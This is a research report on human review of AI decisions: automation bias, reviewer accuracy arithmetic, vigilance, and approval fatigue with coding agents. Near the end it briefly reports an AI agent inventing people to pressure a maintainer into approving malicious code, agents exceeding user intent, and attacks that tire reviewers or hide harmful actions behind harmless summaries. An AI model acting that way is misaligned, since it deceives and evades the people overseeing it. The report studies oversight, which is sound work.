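# Human final authority over AI decisions: bias, poor interfaces and manipulation by officials

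## What it means for a human to have the final say

A person has final authority over an AI system when they can accept, change or reject its output before it takes effect. Hospitals, courts, lenders and welfare offices use this arrangement, and the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight one of its main safeguards. In this report, the reviewer is the person who holds this authority, and an override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the AI's recommendation.

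*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender that runs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The agent reads each loan account's repayment history and drafts reminders or proposes restructuring the debt. If it rates an account as risky, it proposes sending the account to collection or freezing it. An employee reviews about three hundred proposals a day, which leaves a little over a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day.

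When a lender's AI system proposes freezing an account, an employee sees the proposal. A well-designed screen also shows the system's confidence, the factors behind the result and the system's known limits. An employee with final authority in the full sense can approve the freeze, replace it with something milder or reject it.

The example also contains a fault that this view does not reveal. The lender does not record gender, but the agent infers from the name that a borrower is probably a woman, and it proposes harsh action against these accounts more often than against others with the same repayment risk. Darapaneni and colleagues planted this fault in an artificial log of 6,000 accounts, and their audit found a gap of 6.0 percentage points at equal risk. Each proposal may look reasonable on its own, so an employee could judge every file with care and still miss the pattern, which appears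 only when someone compares many files.

### In the loop, on the loop and over the loop

Writers on such systems usually classify human involvement by the person's position relative to a "loop" of automated decisions. A human in the loop approves each decision, so the lender freezes no account until the employee agrees. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, so freezes go ahead unless the employee stops them. A human over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews its results in bulk. For example, a manager might decide which accounts the agent may propose to freeze and read the figures each month. Only the manager is likely to notice the gender gap, but by then the lender has already frozen the accounts.

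Usage varies. PDPC, Singapore's data-protection regulator, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing in its model framework for AI governance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises a grave action, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. A policy's readers can't tell from the phrase alone which of these roles its drafters meant. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies and commentators benefit from this vagueness, because the phrase implies safety without specifying what the person does.

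Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a sharper line between being in the loop and on the loop by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, as a "gate", if no decision is made without them, and on the loop, as a "switch", if the decision goes through unless they intervene. One machine can make the same person both. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (a gate) but can only override the choice of route (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for either, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

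A person on the loop has final authority over a decision only if they can stop it before it takes effect, as when an employee can cancel a freeze in the hour before it starts. An employee who reviews last week's freezes can change how the system behaves next week, and perhaps reverse some of the damage, but had no final authority over those freezes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied this kind of later review, in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI and gave feedback on answers the students had already received.

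This report is mostly about gates, which require a person to approve each decision. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described this as the current default, though many expected a move towards monitoring as confidence in the systems grows. A gate guarantees that a person acted, but not that they thought about the case. Baum and Laux do not count someone as an overseer if they must click "approve" on every decision and do so without judgement.

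### Three jobs for one reviewer

Organisations usually give a person the final say for more than one reason. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list the roles that lawmakers expect the person to fill, including correcting errors, correcting bias, adapting a decision to the situation, justifying it and answering for it. Many of these roles can be grouped into three jobs.

The reviewer catches errors, as when a radiologist sees that the AI has marked a harmless shadow as a tumour. The reviewer also supplies context and values. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who receives a computer's estimate of a prisoner's risk of reoffending. The judge knows things about the prisoner that the estimate leaves out, and must also decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison, which no estimate can settle. Finally, the reviewer is a named person who answers for the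 result. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's signature on AI-assisted changes (The Straits Times, *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). The signature can serve as both a check for mistakes and a record of who agreed.

An arrangement can do one of these jobs well and another badly. The loan employee who approves all three hundred proposals gives the lender a named person responsible for every freeze, but catches no errors. A judge may bring moral judgement to a sentence but predict reoffending less accurately than the computer did. A reviewer may spot errors reliably but have no power to explain or defend the lender's policy to the borrower. The claim that human review "works" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found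 that policymakers expected reviewers to guard against errors, bias and inflexibility, and that most of the evidence contradicted this expectation. It adds that the mistaken expectation is itself harmful, because it makes agencies more willing to adopt flawed tools and lets vendors and officials escape blame for them.

Error-catching is the job that researchers can measure most directly, and it has a simple arithmetic.

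### Four outcomes and a formula

On any case the AI's advice is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows it or does not. There are four possible outcomes:

- right advice accepted
- right advice overruled
- wrong advice accepted
- wrong advice corrected

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself, produces over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, produces under-reliance.

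Some researchers first ask the person for an answer without the AI, then record whether the advice changed it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method but notes that when the person's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. The four outcomes above don't require a first answer, but they show only what happened to the advice, not why.

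Let a be the AI's accuracy, o the share of right advice that the reviewer overrules, and c the share of wrong advice that the reviewer corrects to the right answer. The accuracy of the final decisions, F, is then:

F = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

The term a(1 − o) represents right advice that the reviewer keeps, and (1 − a)c represents wrong advice that the reviewer corrects. The definition of c is strict because rejecting a wrong answer guarantees the right one only when a question has two possible answers. With more answers, the reviewer can reject one mistake and make another. In one test in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected the AI's wrong suggestion on a set of low-confidence questions reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

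Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors and overrules 6% of its right answers. The share of final decisions that are right is then F = 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.886, slightly worse than the AI alone. The table below shows why, using counts for 1,000 cases. The last column shows the same reviewer working with a better AI.

| Outcome per 1,000 cases | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
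|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 846 | 931 |
| Right advice overruled | 54 | 59 |
| Wrong advice corrected | 40 | 4 |
| Wrong advice left uncorrected | 60 | 6 |
| Final decisions that are right | 886 | 935 |

The reviewer breaks even when they spoil as many right answers as they repair wrong ones, that is, when a × o = (1 − a) × c, or o = (1 − a)c / a. With the 90% AI, o is 0.04 / 0.90, or about 4.4%. With the 99% AI, it is 0.004 / 0.99, or about 0.4%, so a reviewer who spoils more than about one right answer in 250 makes the results worse.

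A more accurate AI is harder for a reviewer to improve on because it makes fewer errors to correct and gives more right answers that the reviewer could wrongly overrule. Even a reviewer who corrected every error of the 99% AI could add only one percentage point to its accuracy. If a is the AI's accuracy, the reviewer must be more than a / (1 − a) times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one to improve on the AI. That is 9 times for the 90% AI and 99 times for the 99% AI.

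Real reviewers can fall far short of break-even. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw photographs, specifications, the asking price and advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75%. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict overruled 32.2% of its right advice and corrected 43.8% of its wrong advice. Their measured accuracy was 61.8%, which matches the formula (0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438 = 0.618). To break even, they needed to correct wrong advice at three times the rate at which they overruled right advice, but they corrected it at only about 1.4 times that rate.

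When Mishra and colleagues gave people a richer screen, with explanations and separate displays of what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications, final accuracy rose to 66.9%. People overruled right advice less often (22.6%), but they also corrected wrong advice less often (35.4%). Mostly they had become more willing to agree with the AI. Agreeing more often raises F as long as the AI is usually right, but a reviewer who always agrees has o = 0 and c = 0 and scores exactly a. Beating the AI requires telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and there was little sign that the richer screen helped people do this. The participants were lay people, and the study excluded professional dealers, so experts might do better.

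The result extends beyond cars to lie detection. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written statements were lies, with advice presented as coming from an AI. Human involvement either worsened the AI's performance or made no difference. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a program detected lies with 69% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

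An organisation learns little from knowing how often its reviewers override an AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI answers two thirds of yes-or-no questions correctly and a reviewer overrides a third of its answers. The final decisions are all correct if every override falls on an error, but only a third are correct if every override falls on a right answer. The organisation therefore has to measure separately how often reviewers override wrong answers and how often they override right ones, which requires a way to find out later what the right answer was.

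The formula weights all mistakes equally, which favours the AI in some settings. If letting a wrongful freeze stand did ten times as much harm as cancelling a justified one, and all the AI's errors were wrongful freezes, the break-even o for the 90% AI would rise from 4.4% to 44%. The reviewer in the table would then be well worth having. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's other two jobs. A lender might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy so that someone who can listen to the borrower makes the decision.

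### The reviewer who means to decide wrongly

In the formula, o and c describe mistakes made by a reviewer who wants the right answer. Some reviewers know the right answer but want a different one.

For example, an official might review 1,000 findings from a tool that checks public contracts for signs of corruption. The tool is right in 990 cases. The official corrects four of its ten errors and overrules four of its correct findings, all of them warnings about contracts that went to a friend. The official's o is 0.4% and F is 0.99, the same as the accuracy of the tool alone. An honest reviewer who corrected four errors and mistakenly overruled four correct findings at random would have the same scores.

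The remedies differ too. Training, more time and a clearer screen may help an honest reviewer recognise correct advice. The corrupt official had already recognised it, and a more accurate tool would only make it easier to see which warnings to suppress. Another person can stop this official if that person sees the four overrides, has the power to reverse them and does not share the official's interest in the outcome.

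## Accepting wrong advice from an AI

An honest reviewer can fail by accepting wrong advice. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, defined here as in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of experiments from the 1990s. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person acts on a wrong instruction or warning, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

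A radiologist makes an omission error if she overlooks a tumour because the AI did not mark it, and a commission error if she reports a harmless shadow as a tumour because the AI marked it. Drivers make omission errors when they expect the car to react for them. The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car hit an object in its path.

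A reviewer who approves proposals one by one can make both errors but can prevent only one. The lender's employee can reject a wrongful freeze but cannot catch a risky account that the agent failed to flag, because that account never reaches their screen.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A person can follow a wrong recommendation without being biased. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right on 80% of images, an AI is right on 90%, and she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. She does best by always agreeing with it. She will then accept all of its mistakes, ten in every hundred images, but she would have made twenty on her own.

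Checking also takes employees' time. If a check reveals every error, it is worth making when the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by the harm of an error, exceeds the cost of that time. If the AI is wrong about one freeze in ten and a wrongful freeze does £500 of harm, a check is worth up to £50 of the employee's time. But the employee does the checking while the borrower suffers the harm, so the employee can have good reason to skip a check that is worth making overall.

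Counting accepted mistakes is not enough to show automation bias. Researchers must also know that the advice was wrong, which usually means planting the errors, and how people handle the same cases without advice, since they might have made the same mistakes alone. They also have to show that people had better evidence available, knew it was better and could have used it with little effort. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* uses a weaker test, which counts a trainee radiologist's answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee misread the image independently.

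### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the researchers recruited 80 student volunteers and gave half of them the automated aid. Skitka's NASA report describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

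Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 of these events. The aid announced events and told students which button to press, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told the students in advance that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Afterwards, all the students with the aid remembered that the gauges were accurate.

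| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

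According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it. In the NASA figures, this is true of the events that the aid failed to announce, but the students with the aid did better across all 100 events. Their score was close to 88%, the aid's accuracy, which a reviewer who always agreed with it would also have scored.

Ignoring the gauges does not seem to have been a sensible way for the students to save attention for the joystick, because their tracking did not improve. They did not overestimate the aid either, since they guessed it was right about 82% of the time and the true figure was 94%. The commission errors therefore come close to bias in the strict sense, because the students had a source they knew was better and did not use it. However, they were taking part for course credit, and pressing the wrong button harmed nobody.

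### Radiologists and planted mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

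| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI bias may impair accuracy* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023) reports that even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

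These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. The ten right answers at the start also gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, although they had the image in front of them and their task was to read it.

The suggestions were right on 28 of the last 40 images, or 70%. With the previous section's formula and the rates in the table, final accuracy would be about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced group would improve on the suggestions, by about one percentage point. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the study's figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated AI. People may also respond differently to an AI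 that makes mistakes far less often.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the same problem with a chatbot. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of forming one's own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. Their preprint reports three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

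The participants answered seven test questions, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In a question of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could open a chat window with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

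In the main experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chat, which they opened for just over half the questions. When the chat gave them a wrong answer, they submitted that answer 79.8% of the time.

This figure overstates the AI's influence. The wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and people working alone answered only 45.8% of questions correctly. The figure also leaves out every question for which people did not open the chat. A fairer comparison is between everyone who had the chat and the people who worked alone. People with the chat answered 71.0% correctly when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, which is about 14 percentage points lower than people working alone. Since the AI was wrong about half the time, the group with the chat scored about 51% overall, slightly better than people working alone.

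People with the chat were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, against 65%). Those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the others.

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational. Someone who had usually found ChatGPT reliable had no reason to suspect that the researchers had told it to give wrong answers. Their last experiment weakens this defence. About half of the 450 people recruited online earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight after each question whether they were right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. They had a reason to check the AI's answers and could see when following it had made them wrong, yet they still accepted its wrong answers more often than not. They got 45.5% of questions right when the AI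 was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had to answer without it.

The experiments show that people accepted wrong answers from the AI, but they don't measure how much people thought about those answers. Across the three experiments, people who had consulted the AI and received a wrong answer submitted it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every submission of the AI's wrong answer as surrender, even if the person read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

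### Why people accept it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. This variation would make sense if automation bias had several causes. Researchers have proposed at least four, and each predicts something different.

People may accept an AI's wrong advice to save the effort of checking it. If so, they should make fewer errors when the contrary evidence is already in front of them, and more when correcting the AI takes extra steps. Evidence supports both predictions. Skitka gave 200 students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, for example about which of an aircraft's two engines had failed, and told them how reliable each source was. With both sources in plain view, the students had no general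 preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their averages in the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concludes that people in the flight simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked and dismissed them. Bengio and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction required extra effort.

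Time pressure should have the same effect, but the evidence is mixed. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per question, those who opened the chat followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a limit. However, in a pooled analysis that compared people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it and answered correctly, the time limit was linked to following wrong advice more often.

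People may **anchor** on the first number they see, which means it pulls their own estimate towards it even if they go on to examine the evidence. Someone who anchors on a suggestion would often end up between it and the answer they would have given alone, whereas someone saving effort would copy it. The pull would also be about as strong when the number comes from another person, and weaker when people commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion. The mammography results above cannot show whether radiologists anchored, because they record only whether a rating was correct. To test for anchoring, researchers would need to know each radiologist's unaided rating and how far it moved.

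A person may look at the evidence and still defer to a machine because they believe its judgement is better than theirs. If this explains why people accept wrong advice, they should follow identical advice more often when it is attributed to a machine than to a person, and they should favour the machine even when the contrary evidence is equally visible. Skitka's scenarios count against this as a general explanation. But in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

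*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology trainees why they had changed their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say the AI had pointed out something they had missed as to say they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason they gave. A trainee who looks again and sees a missed finding is using the AI as evidence rather than deferring to it. But people's accounts of their own reasoning can be unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in simulated flights tended to "remember" expected signals that had not been there.

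People may accept wrong advice because they feel that the machine shares responsibility for the result. If so, making them solely answerable for errors should lead them to check more, even when checking is no easier and the evidence is the same. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). They were asked after the task, however, so those who had relied on the aid may have described their behaviour this way in hindsight.

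Students in Skitka's scenarios also showed a preference for action that could be mistaken for automation bias. In a nuclear reactor scenario, they leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36 on the scale above) and almost equally towards the gauges when those indicated a shutdown (−0.38). Automated aids usually recommend doing something, so some commission errors may come from a preference for action rather than deference to the machine. Researchers could test this with cases in which the aid wrongly recommends doing nothing.

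### Expertise, warnings and accountability

Experience only partly protected the radiologists in the mammography study from wrong AI advice. It protected readers more in a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

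All three groups did about equally well on these scans without AI. The inexperienced readers could often recognise a harmless scan, but many changed their minds when the AI disagreed. Skill therefore does not explain the difference between the groups, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

An organisation's experts may also lose some of their skills after it introduces AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had become worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after their workplace introduced it.

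A general warning that an AI can be wrong does little to stop people from following its bad advice. The students in the flight simulator knew that the aid could be wrong and followed most of its wrong instructions anyway. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes similar behaviour with chest X-rays, where clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

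More specific training works better against commission errors, in which people follow an automated aid's wrong instructions. In a later simulator experiment, Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions, told a second that they must check them, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of six wrong instructions, and only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference. None of the training reduced omission errors, in which the aid misses an event and so gives people no instruction to question.

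Feedback may help because people learn which of their decisions were wrong. Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment, so their experiment cannot show which one made people reject more wrong advice. Organisations can give reviewers similar feedback through "reliance drills", Bengio and colleagues' term for tests of whether employees rely too much on an AI. A drill with planted errors would also measure c, the share of wrong advice that reviewers correct.

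Making people accountable works less reliably than the responsibility-sharing explanation suggests. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This does not prove that the feeling caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more often.

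Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews in the simulator were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. The co-pilots were supposed to help monitor the instruments, but they also had to solve multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons.

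## Fatigue, rare errors and too many approvals

Reviewers who begin by checking carefully tend to check less as they go on, partly because they get tired and partly because they learn to stop looking when nearly everything they check turns out to be fine.

Suppose an employee approves or rejects 100 AI proposals an hour, and one proposal in 200 is wrong. She has 36 seconds for each proposal and meets an error about once every two hours, or four times in an eight-hour day. If she approved everything for half an hour without reading it, there would be a 78% chance that all 50 proposals were correct (0.995 to the power of 50 is 0.78). With a better AI that made one error in 2,000 proposals, she would meet an error about once every 20 hours, or once in two and a half working days.

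### Attention over time

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they monitor for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces research on it to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

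*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reproduces results from three early laboratories where about 30 targets appeared each hour. Within two hours, the share of targets that people missed rose from about 15% to 25% in one laboratory and from around 30% to just under 50% in the other two.

Researchers still disagree about what changes in the watcher. People may become worse at telling targets from non-targets. They may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting one. Or they may stop looking for stretches at a time. A reviewer who wants stronger evidence before objecting corrects fewer of the AI's errors but also overrules fewer of its right answers. If she has instead become worse at telling errors from right answers, she corrects fewer errors without that benefit.

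A 1965 experiment by Broadbent and Gregory comes closest to the work of someone who must approve each decision. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and people had to say each time whether it was a slightly brighter target. Their ability to tell the flashes apart did not decline, and Broadbent and Gregory suggested that people doing such tasks grow reluctant to report doubtful cases. Two years earlier, Mackworth and Taylor had found a real loss of ability in people watching for brief pauses in a moving clock hand. *The vigilance decrement* describes recent challenges to the view that people lose ability, partly because people who have stopped paying attention can produce similar data.

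These tests were also harder than office work in one respect, because the targets disappeared immediately. A proposal to freeze a borrower's account stays on the screen until the employee acts, so she can miss a fault in it only if she doesn't read or understand the proposal.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that organisations' reminders to stay alert may not work.

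### Rare errors

Even a well-rested reviewer can miss errors because they are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. They also decided much faster that an image had no tool when tools were rare, which suggests that they gave up the search sooner.

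Some of the misses in such experiments happen because people answer too quickly, and they can catch these errors if they can correct their last answer. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and US airport screeners show the effect too, not just students in laboratories, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

Mind wandering may connect the prevalence effect with the vigilance decrement. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If that holds outside the laboratory, reviewers often miss rare errors because they are thinking about something else, not because they have weighed the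 errors and judged them harmless.

Any particular kind of error is rarer than errors as a whole, which makes it harder for a reviewer to catch. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

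In the example, 0.5% of the proposals the employee reviews contain errors. If these fall into ten equally common kinds (a wrong borrower, a misread payment date and so on), each kind appears in 0.05% of proposals, well inside the range where the players did badly. Reading a loan file differs from scanning a picture, so we can't assume the 27% applies to her. Still, she has little chance to learn what each kind of error looks like.

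### How approving becomes a habit

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they review each one less carefully. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, who compares it to alert fatigue in hospitals. He says new emergency room staff jump at every alarm, find that the patient is well, and stop getting up after enough false alarms. Amazon sells AI agents and would gain if customers needed fewer human checks, but the mechanism Brandwine describes is not new.

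Clinicians and people who approve AI decisions have both learned to press whichever button lets them continue working. Clinicians habitually dismiss the machine and approvers habitually agree with it, so an auditor would see a high override rate in the clinic and a low one among approvers.

The habit forms because approving a proposal immediately clears it from the employee's queue, while rejecting it may mean she has to explain why or find an alternative. If she cuts her reading time from 36 seconds to six, she finishes 200 proposals in 20 minutes instead of two hours. On average, those 200 contain one error. If she misses it, the harm may surface weeks later in another department, and nobody will tell her. So almost every hasty approval makes rushing seem safe to her.

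Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described prompting AI agents and approving their actions, but sometimes checking only whether the final result worked. How much they checked depended on how much they thought was at stake, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. This is a sensible way to ration attention as long as people recognise which requests are dangerous. Some accounts suggested that participants had also relaxed their checking without noticing it at the time.

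### What users of coding agents approve

The best figures on approval come from coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask permission before they run a command or change a file. A dangerous command might delete a company's database or send its passwords to a stranger. Anthropic's early account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

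An approval rate of 97% could reflect mostly safe commands rather than carelessness, so Anthropic also tested how 1,053 paid professional testers responded to a dangerous one. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

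The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether it randomised how late in a session the command appeared. But about five testers in six approved a dangerous command even before they had seen many requests, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the approvals. The testers may already have had a habit of approving requests from earlier work, or they may have failed to recognise the danger. They also had little to lose, since the computer and the code were not theirs.

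Suppose the employee in the worked example caught errors at these rates. In a 40-hour week, she would see 4,000 proposals containing 20 errors. The lender would be paying her a full salary to catch three or four of those errors at the early rate, or one at the late rate.

Anthropic ran the experiment to support a product change, which is a reason to treat the results with caution. Its "auto mode" replaces most permission requests with a second AI model that blocks commands it considers dangerous. This model blocked 89% of the planted commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that it would have allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to the model's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The comparison does not show how many safe commands each would have blocked, and it tests average users rather than careful ones. In its earlier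 account, Anthropic reported that the model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It said auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of these rejections surely reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake in the plan, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. It does show that they are willing to refuse when a request is about what they want done.

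Many users go beyond approving requests quickly and turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. A company that relies on these users as its human safeguard has no safeguard while the requests are off.

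*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers who tire reviewers with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary. Careful review still happens. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a human maintainer who refused malicious code in July 2026, although an AI agent had invented several people to press for approval of the code.

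### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The experiments so far concern hours of work. Over months and years, a reviewer may also lose the knowledge that review requires. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and human operators watched them.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, put the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour when little happens. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

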